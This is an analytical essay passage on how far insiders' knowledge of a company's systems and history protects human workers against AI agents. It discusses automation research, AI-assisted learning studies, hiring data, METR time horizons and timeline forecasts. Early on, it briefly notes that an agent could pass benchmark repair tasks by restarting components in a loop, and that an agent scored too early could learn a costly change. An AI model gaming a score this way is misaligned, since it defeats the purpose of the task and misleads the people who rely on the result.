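| Retire an old invoice format | Whether the company has broken a promise | Perhaps never | No |

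The sales report suits Mollick's argument well because readers can judge it immediately, there are plenty of old reports to learn from, and a bad one does little harm. Repairing the failing service also has a measurable result, but the measure has to be right. A program could pass some ITBench repair problems by restarting components in a loop, and an agent trained on that score would learn to do the same.

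The billing query shows how delayed feedback can mislead an agent. Suppose the fast version saves $20 a day but causes a lockout at the end of the month that costs $5,000. After a week, the change appears to have saved $140, but after a 30-day month it has lost $4,400. An agent scored after a week would learn to repeat the mistake. Waiting until the end of the month would give it very few examples, because a company has only twelve month-ends a year.

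For the billing query, knowing the history mainly avoids an expensive experiment. The lockout is a fact about how the software behaves, and an agent could discover it safely by running a copy of the system with the date set to the last day of the month, though it would have to think of doing so. A reader commenting on Mollick's 2025 essay brings up Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence until they know why it was put there. An agent with enough skill could treat an oddly slow query as such a fence and investigate before changing it.

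The right decision about the invoice format depends on its history. Suppose a sales manager promised a customer three years ago that the company would keep the old format until 2028. The new format is better by every measure, and a test on a copy of the system would find nothing wrong with it. Retiring the old one is a mistake only because of that promise. Legal settlements, exceptions granted to one department, and assurances given to staff after a bad reorganization work the same way. No amount of training on results would reveal them, because they determine whether a result is good or bad.

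Mollick's rule for which businesses are safe doesn't distinguish between these cases. Insight Partners' *The jagged frontier of generative AI* (2026) quotes him as telling companies that they are in trouble if customers value their output, but have some hope if the process matters, such as the conversations that go into a report. Customers value a billing system almost entirely for its output, so by his rule, knowledge of how it works should be losing value. That is probably true for the query, but the promise about invoices still holds.

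An agent can keep that promise as reliably as a person if somebody tells it about the promise or it finds the old email. If the manager made the promise over the phone and has since left, only the customer remembers it, and the company's other employees know no more than the agent does.

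## Do people keep their own context when agents do the work?

A company can lose track of a promise when the manager who made it leaves. It can also lose context while everyone stays, if agents take over the work through which people learned how its systems behave. The human advantage could therefore shrink even if agents stopped improving.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants where computers ran the process and operators took over when something went wrong. Designers saw operators as unreliable and tried to remove them, but left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Emergencies required more skill than usual, but automation had left operators with less practice.

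Bainbridge distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that such operators lose. One is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. People develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and they find it harder to recall when they rarely need it. The other is a picture of what the plant is doing now, which operators build from their own predictions and decisions. Operators who ran a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer must act without this picture.

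The first kind resembles knowledge of infrastructure and history, and the second is knowledge of live state. When an agent wakes an engineer at two in the morning, she could lack both, because she may not have worked on the failing service for months.

People don't keep much of their context by watching a computer do the work. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and so still has authority over it but has lost much of the context for using that authority.

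Her remedies include letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift and having them practice on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. Grigorev's rule of running every destructive Terraform step himself may similarly keep him in practice.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, supported by a few studies of process control and flying. Software engineers can often undo a change or look back through recorded measurements, so they may need to remember less about the system. Experiments on AI-assisted programming test her argument more directly.

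### Learning a new library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment for Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

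The AI group scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the group without AI, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives it as 17%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

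Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
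| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The average across the table is 51%, so the group without AI must have averaged about 66%. The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, which suggests that people who used AI to understand the library learned about as much as those without it. But these groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions.

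Trio is a public library, so the quiz measured skill rather than operational context. The assistant only answered in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with agents, because agents require less thought about what to ask.

### Do developers understand code that AI wrote for them?

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, used a crossover design like the one with Ana and Ben to test what people know about their own code. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chat, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked participants to find them without help.

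| Code | Errors found | Adjusted time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People knew the AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. The difference between the first two rows is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). It is also small compared with the time AI saved. Participants finished the programming task about ten minutes sooner with AI and then spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors, so they would have to search the code about 20 times to lose the time they had saved.

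That calculation probably makes AI look better than it should. Participants wrote a single method for each task and looked for errors in the same session, while they still remembered their work. Some expected the difference to grow with larger programs. People may also forget AI-assisted code faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 24% of students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their code immediately afterwards, and 41% couldn't at a later test. Among students who had worked without AI, the figure was 4% both times.

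Agents seem to leave people with less understanding than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group built a more accurate game in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without an agent, the agent group's earlier advantage mostly disappeared.

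Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. The file-by-file group already knew more about web programming, but it still scored below the chatbot group's average.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) is the study closest to real work. Ten professional developers used GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines, and were afterwards asked to explain what they had built. One developer, who said "I didn't really look at any files," passed 112 of 136 tests but scored zero for understanding. Another passed only 31 tests but explained the work well.

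For the other eight, performance and understanding went together. The four who did well on both spent only 1.5% of the session looking at code, but about a quarter of it watching the agent work. So it seems possible to understand a change without reading much code, though a sample of ten is too small to show whether watching the agent helped.

Some evidence is more reassuring. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment that found no major difference in understanding between people who used AI and people who didn't. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files written by agents and classed over 90% of the code's constructs as basic, so most programmers could read them. Naur would answer that a person can understand every line without knowing why the program is designed the way it is.

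These experiments are short, and many of the participants were students. Based on their results, people probably understand less when they hand over a whole task, but the experiments don't show how quickly an engineer's understanding would decline after ten years of knowing a company's systems.

### Where the history goes

Engineers can fall behind without forgetting anything, because agents add code faster than people can learn it. Honeycomb (2026), a software company, reports that its main codebase doubled to 1.94 million lines in sixteen and a half months. The previous doubling took nearly three years. AI helped write or review most of the new code. To keep knowing the same share of the codebase, an engineer would have had to learn roughly as much in those months as in all her previous years there.

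Practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describe accepting working code before anyone can explain it, which the paper calls comprehension debt. When such code breaks, some teams ask an agent to find the fault because nobody on the team understands the code. That may be the quickest repair each time, but someone loses a chance to learn the system.

When an agent repairs the billing query, its software can save the detailed history: the request, the files it opened, the commands it ran, the test results and the reasons it gave. An engineer who did the repair by hand kept her reasons in her head unless she wrote them down. Saving the agent's history raises the share of context that the company has recorded, *r* in the earlier example, without anyone writing documentation.

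We can use the same invented numbers to illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose new work replaces half of the relevant context over a few years, and agents' logs capture 90% of the new half while the employee learns only 30% of it.

| | At first | After agents do half the work |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded anywhere (*r*) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Agent, with the same access and skill | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Employee | 0.50 | 0.40 |

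The employee's lead over the agent almost disappears, mostly because the employee is learning less. The model has not improved or gained wider access.

People would still know about the things they are involved in, including goals, promises and relationships. An agent's log may contain a request to speed up the billing page but not the lunch where an important customer complained about it. A sales manager would still know about a promise to keep the old invoice format, however many changes agents make to the code. Some of this knowledge will also end up in the logs when people explain to agents why they want something.

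A company could also have a record of every change and still have no person or agent who understands the design. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents, too, can struggle to understand code. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that a team needs enough shared understanding of a system to change it safely. The team can lose that understanding gradually while the software keeps working.

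*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviews 76 articles and other sources by practitioners, who see AI as both a cause of cognitive debt and a possible remedy. They recommend preserving the reasons for design decisions and taking time to rebuild understanding.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

When experienced staff leave, companies lose the context they had, and have usually replaced it by hiring younger people who learn it on the job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds signs that fewer younger people are learning this way. The paper uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could do.

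Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the decline comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving.

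Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which textbooks and courses teach, but complements the tacit knowledge that people gain from experience. To test this, they scored occupations on both. The codified score depends mainly on how much formal education a job requires, and the tacit score on required work experience and on-the-job training. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in jobs with high codified scores, and faster for workers in mid-career and later in jobs with high tacit scores.

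This is weak evidence that operational context protects experienced staff. Years of experience also build general skill, and because the scores describe whole occupations, they can't distinguish a good accountant from one who knows a particular company's books. The codified result is also no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

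AI may not be the main cause of the decline either. The rival explanations have held up differently:

- *Interest rates* rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to them barely changes the result, and the researchers had already argued in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that rates don't explain it well.
- *Remote work* may make it harder to train young staff. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, find that it accounts for much of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't find this in the payroll data.
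- *Education* matters more. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. But if AI replaces what college teaches, this adjustment removes some of AI's own effect.
- *The pandemic* raised young people's employment in the most exposed jobs by 13 points relative to the least exposed. The relative position of those jobs has since fallen by about 30 points, so 13 of those points only reverse the earlier boom.

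The pattern is also much weaker in a national survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in the survey, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 13.2 points in the payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Young people in the payroll sample have clearly lost ground in exposed jobs, but how much of that is due to AI is uncertain.

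### Who learns the system next?

A shortage of people who know a company's systems would take years to appear. Bainbridge saw the same delay in automated plants, whose first supervisors were former manual operators. She reported a concern that these plants were "riding on" the former operators' skills, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

Suppose 30 engineers know a company's systems well, a tenth of them leave each year, and a new hire needs three years to learn the systems as well as they do. Hiring three people a year keeps the number at 30. If the company cuts this to two, nothing changes for about three years, because earlier hires are still finishing their training. The number then falls to 29, to 28 a year later, and eventually towards 20. If the company notices in the fifth year and goes back to hiring three, the number will keep falling for about three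 more years.

Ordinary statistics would give little warning if people stopped learning skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption show much more about how companies use people's existing skills than about whether the next generation is acquiring any.

The juniors companies do hire may also learn less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once they no longer had it. People asked more often when help was easy to get. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing practice improved more slowly, unless they had also taken part in elite contests. In both studies, people who would have learned less anyway may have turned to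 AI more.

Companies have some reason to keep teaching employees their internal systems. If a firm trains a junior in Python, she may take that skill to a competitor that paid nothing for the training, but her knowledge of the firm's billing system is of little use there. Still, the firm will pay to teach that system only if it expects to need people who know it, and it may decide that agents with good logs are enough.

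### Do agents help newcomers learn faster?

An agent can answer a newcomer's questions about a system at any hour, so the people who do join may need less time to become useful. The largest dataset on this comes from DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026), published in DX's newsletter Engineering Enablement, covers 400 companies and counts the days until a new developer's tenth accepted code change. Daily AI users took an average of 33 days in April 2026, down from 39 in late 2025. In an earlier analysis, the average at some companies was 91 days without AI and 49 with daily use.

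Microsoft tracks the same milestone. Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) report in *EngThrive* that by a developer's tenth change, the company has a better than even chance of predicting their pattern of output for the next two years. They say that even fixing a typo helps, because a newcomer has to set up the tools, find their way around the code and learn how the team reviews changes.

Now that an agent can do much of the work, a new developer could reach her tenth change in a month and know less about the system than someone who took three months in 2023. Engineering Enablement acknowledges that this milestone doesn't measure how well new hires understand the systems they work on.

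*Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment, offers better evidence on speed. Developers who used AI finished a task with unfamiliar Java tools in 30.7% less time at the median, and many participants said AI made it easier to get started. But the tools were public rather than internal to a company, and finishing sooner doesn't show that the developers learned more.

Newcomers may also get less from the same tool than people who already know the system. *LACY* (2026) cites a study in which experienced contributors to a project gave expert-level insights 70% of the time when using AI, compared with 48% for less experienced contributors. *LACY* proposes AI-assisted tours that lead newcomers through the code step by step, but notes that no published study has evaluated such tours in company onboarding.

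A company could get a better measure by adapting Oertel and colleagues' method. It would plant faults in a copy of its system and see how quickly new hires could find them unaided after three months. It would then compare those who had learned with an agent to those who had learned from colleagues.

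## What do trends and forecasts say about how long the advantage lasts?

How long insiders stay ahead depends on how fast agents improve and how fast people learn or forget. Probably the best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how many hours a human needs to do it. An insider and a newcomer can take very different amounts of time on the same task, so it matters whose time METR uses.

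### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

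The curve assumes that doubling a task's length always cuts the odds of success by the same factor. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, then:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

A hypothetical agent with a two-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.7 would succeed on 89% of 15-minute tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 30 minutes.

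A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary a lot in difficulty. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third.

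METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, and gives people and agents the same instructions. Most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

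### The November 2026 update

In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November, it published a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

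The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new task suite are estimates, so the length of the longest tasks is less certain than that of the older tasks.

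Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 revision, had already put the recent pace at tenfold, but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, would by then take up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. The November figures show no slowdown so far.

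Models did worse on tasks that require judgment and give no quick feedback. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

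To design an evaluation that METR would use, an agent needs good judgment, but it also helps to know what METR has tried, what it can afford to run and which questions its staff care about this year. Scoring a philosophical argument requires almost none of that context, so models' failure at it suggests that at least part of the weakness is in judgment, which more documents about METR wouldn't fix. But METR had only a few tasks of this kind, so it's hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

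Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found something similar across other benchmarks. It found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. It cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Much operational work is hard to check. For example, nobody can tell immediately whether a change to the billing system has broken an old promise.

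### Benchmarks closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations, product designs and data analyses. Reviewers decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

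That is a very large improvement in thirteen months, but a freelance project has unusually little missing context. A client who hires a stranger has to write down what she wants and attach the files. The human freelancer didn't know the client's history either, so missing history probably explains few of Fable 5.2's remaining failures. The index measures how well agents work when someone has already written down the context an outsider needs.

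In simulated workplaces, agents have to find some of the operational context themselves. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, imitates a small software firm with code, shared files and a chat system where language models play the colleagues. The best agent in the 2025 results completed about 30% of 175 tasks. One agent that couldn't find the right person to ask gave another user that person's name. Current models would presumably do much better. But because the firm has no real past, even a high score would show only that an agent can look things up and ask questions. It wouldn't show that the agent can cope with thirty years of forgotten decisions.

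Data from inside AI companies are the hardest to reconcile with METR's curve. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the horizons predicted by their models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

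Missing context could produce a gap like this, but so could vague requests, stricter standards or impossible tasks. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection and acknowledges that the index he used to predict the horizons may not be ideal. The comparison is good evidence that agents are much less reliable at real work than on METR's tasks, but only weak evidence about why.

### Albanie's context overhang

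The AI researcher Samuel Albanie expected missing context to have the opposite effect on the trend. In 2025, in a comment on METR's first time-horizon paper, he predicted that horizons would rise faster than METR's curve, because agents would soon get information that nobody had yet given them. He called this information a "context overhang". His argument has five steps:

1. People benefit greatly from getting to know a system before they work on it.
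2. Models take in text much faster than people, but agents don't receive what a new employee receives.
3. Once they do, they will gain at least most of what people gain from settling in.
4. Many long and valuable tasks depend on this kind of knowledge.
5. METR's curve comes from tasks that don't depend on it, so the curve will be too cautious as tasks get longer, if they are to remain representative.

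The evidence that operational context greatly helps people has hardly grown. Albanie relied on METR's comparison of its maintainers with outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long on a few small jobs. He rounded the ratio to ten and acknowledged that METR's staff may also have been unusually good at such tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on jobs that take an insider days.

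He was right about reading speed. He imagined an agent that had processed 10,000 emails, 100,000 chat threads and the most relevant code. At a rough guess of 300 tokens an email and 500 a thread, the messages alone come to 53 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than a year to read them. Several copies of a model could process them in a small fraction of that time.

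Agents have also started to get the missing information, as he expected. He listed chat threads, plans, emails, meeting transcripts and old terminal sessions, and thought companies would overcome format and security obstacles because the information was so valuable. OpenAI's data agent now reads Slack and internal documents, and Anthropic's on-call agent monitors the channels where engineers announce changes. Many other companies have moved more slowly, and Slack's restrictions on outside applications have made some records harder to reach than when he wrote.

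The claim that agents will benefit as much as people from this information has held up least well. Fifty-three million tokens would fill a million-token context window more than fifty times, so an agent has to search, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments with skills, much of the benefit disappeared when agents had to search. Agents on Continual Learning Bench also gained only modestly from experience. The models in both studies are older than Fable 5.2, so the claim may yet come true, but supplying the documents did not produce the expected benefit on its own.

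Albanie's fourth step, about valuable work, has the most support. METR agrees that most real work draws on prior context, and the low internal horizons at OpenAI and Google are at least consistent with it.

METR's curve did then steepen, with its doubling time falling from seven months to 3.6. More reinforcement learning on checkable work seems a likelier cause than the added context Albanie's prediction relied on, because the tasks behind the faster trend were still mostly self-contained and gave agents no company emails or chat threads. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon, which measures the kind of work Albanie had in mind, grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's curve. So far, those figures show no sharp rise from supplying context.

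### How many months is an insider's speed worth?

The same ratio of 5 to 18 gives a rough estimate of how far behind METR's curve an agent would be if we counted its horizon in insiders' hours. Suppose that an experienced employee is *k* times as fast as a newcomer. A task that takes the newcomer 40 hours then takes the employee 40/*k* hours. The agent's horizon has to grow by a factor of *k* before the employee's figure reaches 40. With a doubling time of *d* months, that takes

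lag = *d* × log₂ *k*

| How much faster insiders are (*k*) | A newcomer's 40 hours, in insiders' hours | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 hours | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 4 hours | 12 months | 23 months |
| 18 times | 2.2 hours | 15 months | 29 months |

On these figures, an agent that can do a newcomer's working week today could do an experienced employee's working week in about a year. Albanie's argument implies that if insiders are ten times as fast because of what they know, an agent that received and used all of that knowledge would immediately gain about a year's progress in its time horizon, measured in insiders' hours.

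The lag grows slowly as insiders get faster because the horizon grows exponentially. Making insiders twice as fast adds only one more doubling, or 3.6 months. The lag also doesn't depend on the exact length of today's horizon, which is quite uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would move a 12-month lag by less than 1.2 months.

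But the calculation rests on three assumptions, and each could be badly wrong.

The ratio of a newcomer's time to an insider's may not be constant. METR's contractors seemed to need about 80 extra minutes whatever the job. If that held for longer tasks, a job that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider 38 hours and 40 minutes, and the lag would be about five days. A large, old system might raise the ratio instead. If a newcomer had to spend four weeks learning the system before doing a one-week job, she would take five times as long as an insider, and the ratio would be even higher for a shorter job. The lag therefore depends on how much someone has to learn for a particular job, which no one has measured for long tasks.

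Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Several of the gaps between METR's maintainers and contractors span this flat stretch of his curve. A straight line fits better at longer task lengths, but the trend in AI time horizons could still slow, or speed up if AI helps to build better AI.

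The calculation uses speed as a proxy for success. It assumes that an agent without context will eventually finish the task, as a slow newcomer would. This assumption was about right for the 2024 models that METR tried on its own repository, but it fails when a task depends on a fact that the agent can't find, such as a promise made over the phone.

Missing facts affect horizons in a different way. Return to the invented agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, and suppose that some share of tasks of every length depends on a fact it can't obtain. It fails all of those and does as well as before on the rest:

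| Share of tasks that need an unavailable fact | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 min | 30 min |
| 10% | 96 min | 15 min |
| 20% | 72 min | None |

At 20%, the agent can't reach 80% success on tasks of any length, however skilled it becomes. A few missing facts could therefore make an agent unreliable at work even while its 50% horizon kept growing exponentially with new models. This might partly explain why the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google are so short, though impossible requests would have the same effect.

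Applying the lag formula to Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 gives lags of 18 and 19 months, close to the estimates from METR's contractors. That match would be reassuring if the ratio were constant, but Naam estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If it keeps widening, agents at real companies won't just follow METR's curve a year or two late. A simple lag will look much more plausible if the internal horizons also start doubling every 3.6 months.

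### Evidence from Anthropic

In Anthropic's staff surveys in 2026, understanding the organization's priorities was among the weaknesses listed for its models. Missing context should be less of a problem at Anthropic than at most companies, because it builds the agents it uses and its engineers know how to connect them to its systems. Priorities are a good example of operational context, since they change often and a planning document may not mention that staff have dropped a project without announcing it. But choosing between conflicting priorities also takes judgment, so we can't tell from the surveys how much a better briefing would help.

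These surveys deserve some caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic made in its February risk report and thought that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence about overall risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of giving well-calibrated answers to them. Staff may be better at naming weaknesses than at estimating their importance, and a list of weaknesses doesn't show how much poor understanding of priorities held the models back.

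METR then spent 11 weeks, between August and October, studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

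METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If operational context were a hard limit on agents, we might expect to see it in research at Anthropic, where researchers have to know which experiments have already failed, which results nobody trusts and what else is using the computers. So the finding is some evidence against the idea that missing context will soon stop progress.

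This evidence is weak, partly because outsiders can't examine it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check whether or how METR weighed organizational knowledge.

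A more basic problem is that Anthropic's researchers know the company's history and can supply it to agents as they work, so the acceleration reflects what insiders and agents achieve together. It could occur whether humans have a large advantage in context or none. To distinguish these possibilities, Anthropic would have to ask equally skilled people from outside the company to direct the same agents, then compare the results.

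METR has tried part of such an experiment, though it varied the model rather than the people's knowledge. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had the same task, so the improvement came from the model and not from extra information about an organization. METR calls the study a pilot, and a fixed task can't show whether the newer model would have helped as much with a job that depended on years of history.

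### Three dated forecasts

Forecasters disagree about the dates by decades, largely because they expect different things to hold agents back.

| Who and when | Forecast | Main reason | What happens to operational context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027; a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | AI is already speeding up AI research | Agents acquire it, or manage without it, as their other abilities improve |
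| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level learning on the job after another 5 to 10 years of progress | Models can't yet learn skills specific to a company | It protects people until models learn as people do, then only briefly |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Large economic effects over decades | People and organizations change slowly | It can lose its value to agents long before companies change who does the work |

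The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Previously, even its most bullish author gave only even odds that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect such an AI in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 was below 4%.

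They reach their dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent growth in models' research taste, meaning their ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. Using employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The more detailed model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027.

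An agent's knowledge of its organization affects these extrapolations only indirectly, because agents that lacked important context would automate fewer tasks and help employees less. Leaving context out as a separate variable is reasonable as long as the remaining tasks resemble those that AI has already taken over. But if companies automate the self-contained tasks first, the last tasks will depend most on context, and extending the early trend in a straight line will predict a date that is too soon.

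Their definition of the milestone requires a lot of context. A company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. That human team could include outsiders, but a real company that fired its own staff would also lose any knowledge they had never recorded. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study, reaches similarly early dates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year.

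Patel gives operational context the largest role of the three because he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. In December 2025, he predicted that AI companies would release in 2026 something they called continual learning, and that it would be progress but fall well short of how people learn. He expected models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 but not to have automated all knowledge work.

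Patel also rejects the idea that companies are simply slow to adopt AI, which he calls "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell who is good and a bad hire is expensive. A model that learned like a person would be easier to take on, since it could read a company's whole Slack and Drive in minutes and pick up what the company's other AI employees had learned. Patel and Albanie agree that agents could absorb a company's records very quickly, but Patel doesn't think that reading them is enough for today's models. In his account, an insider's advantage could last until the early or middle 2030s and then disappear fast.

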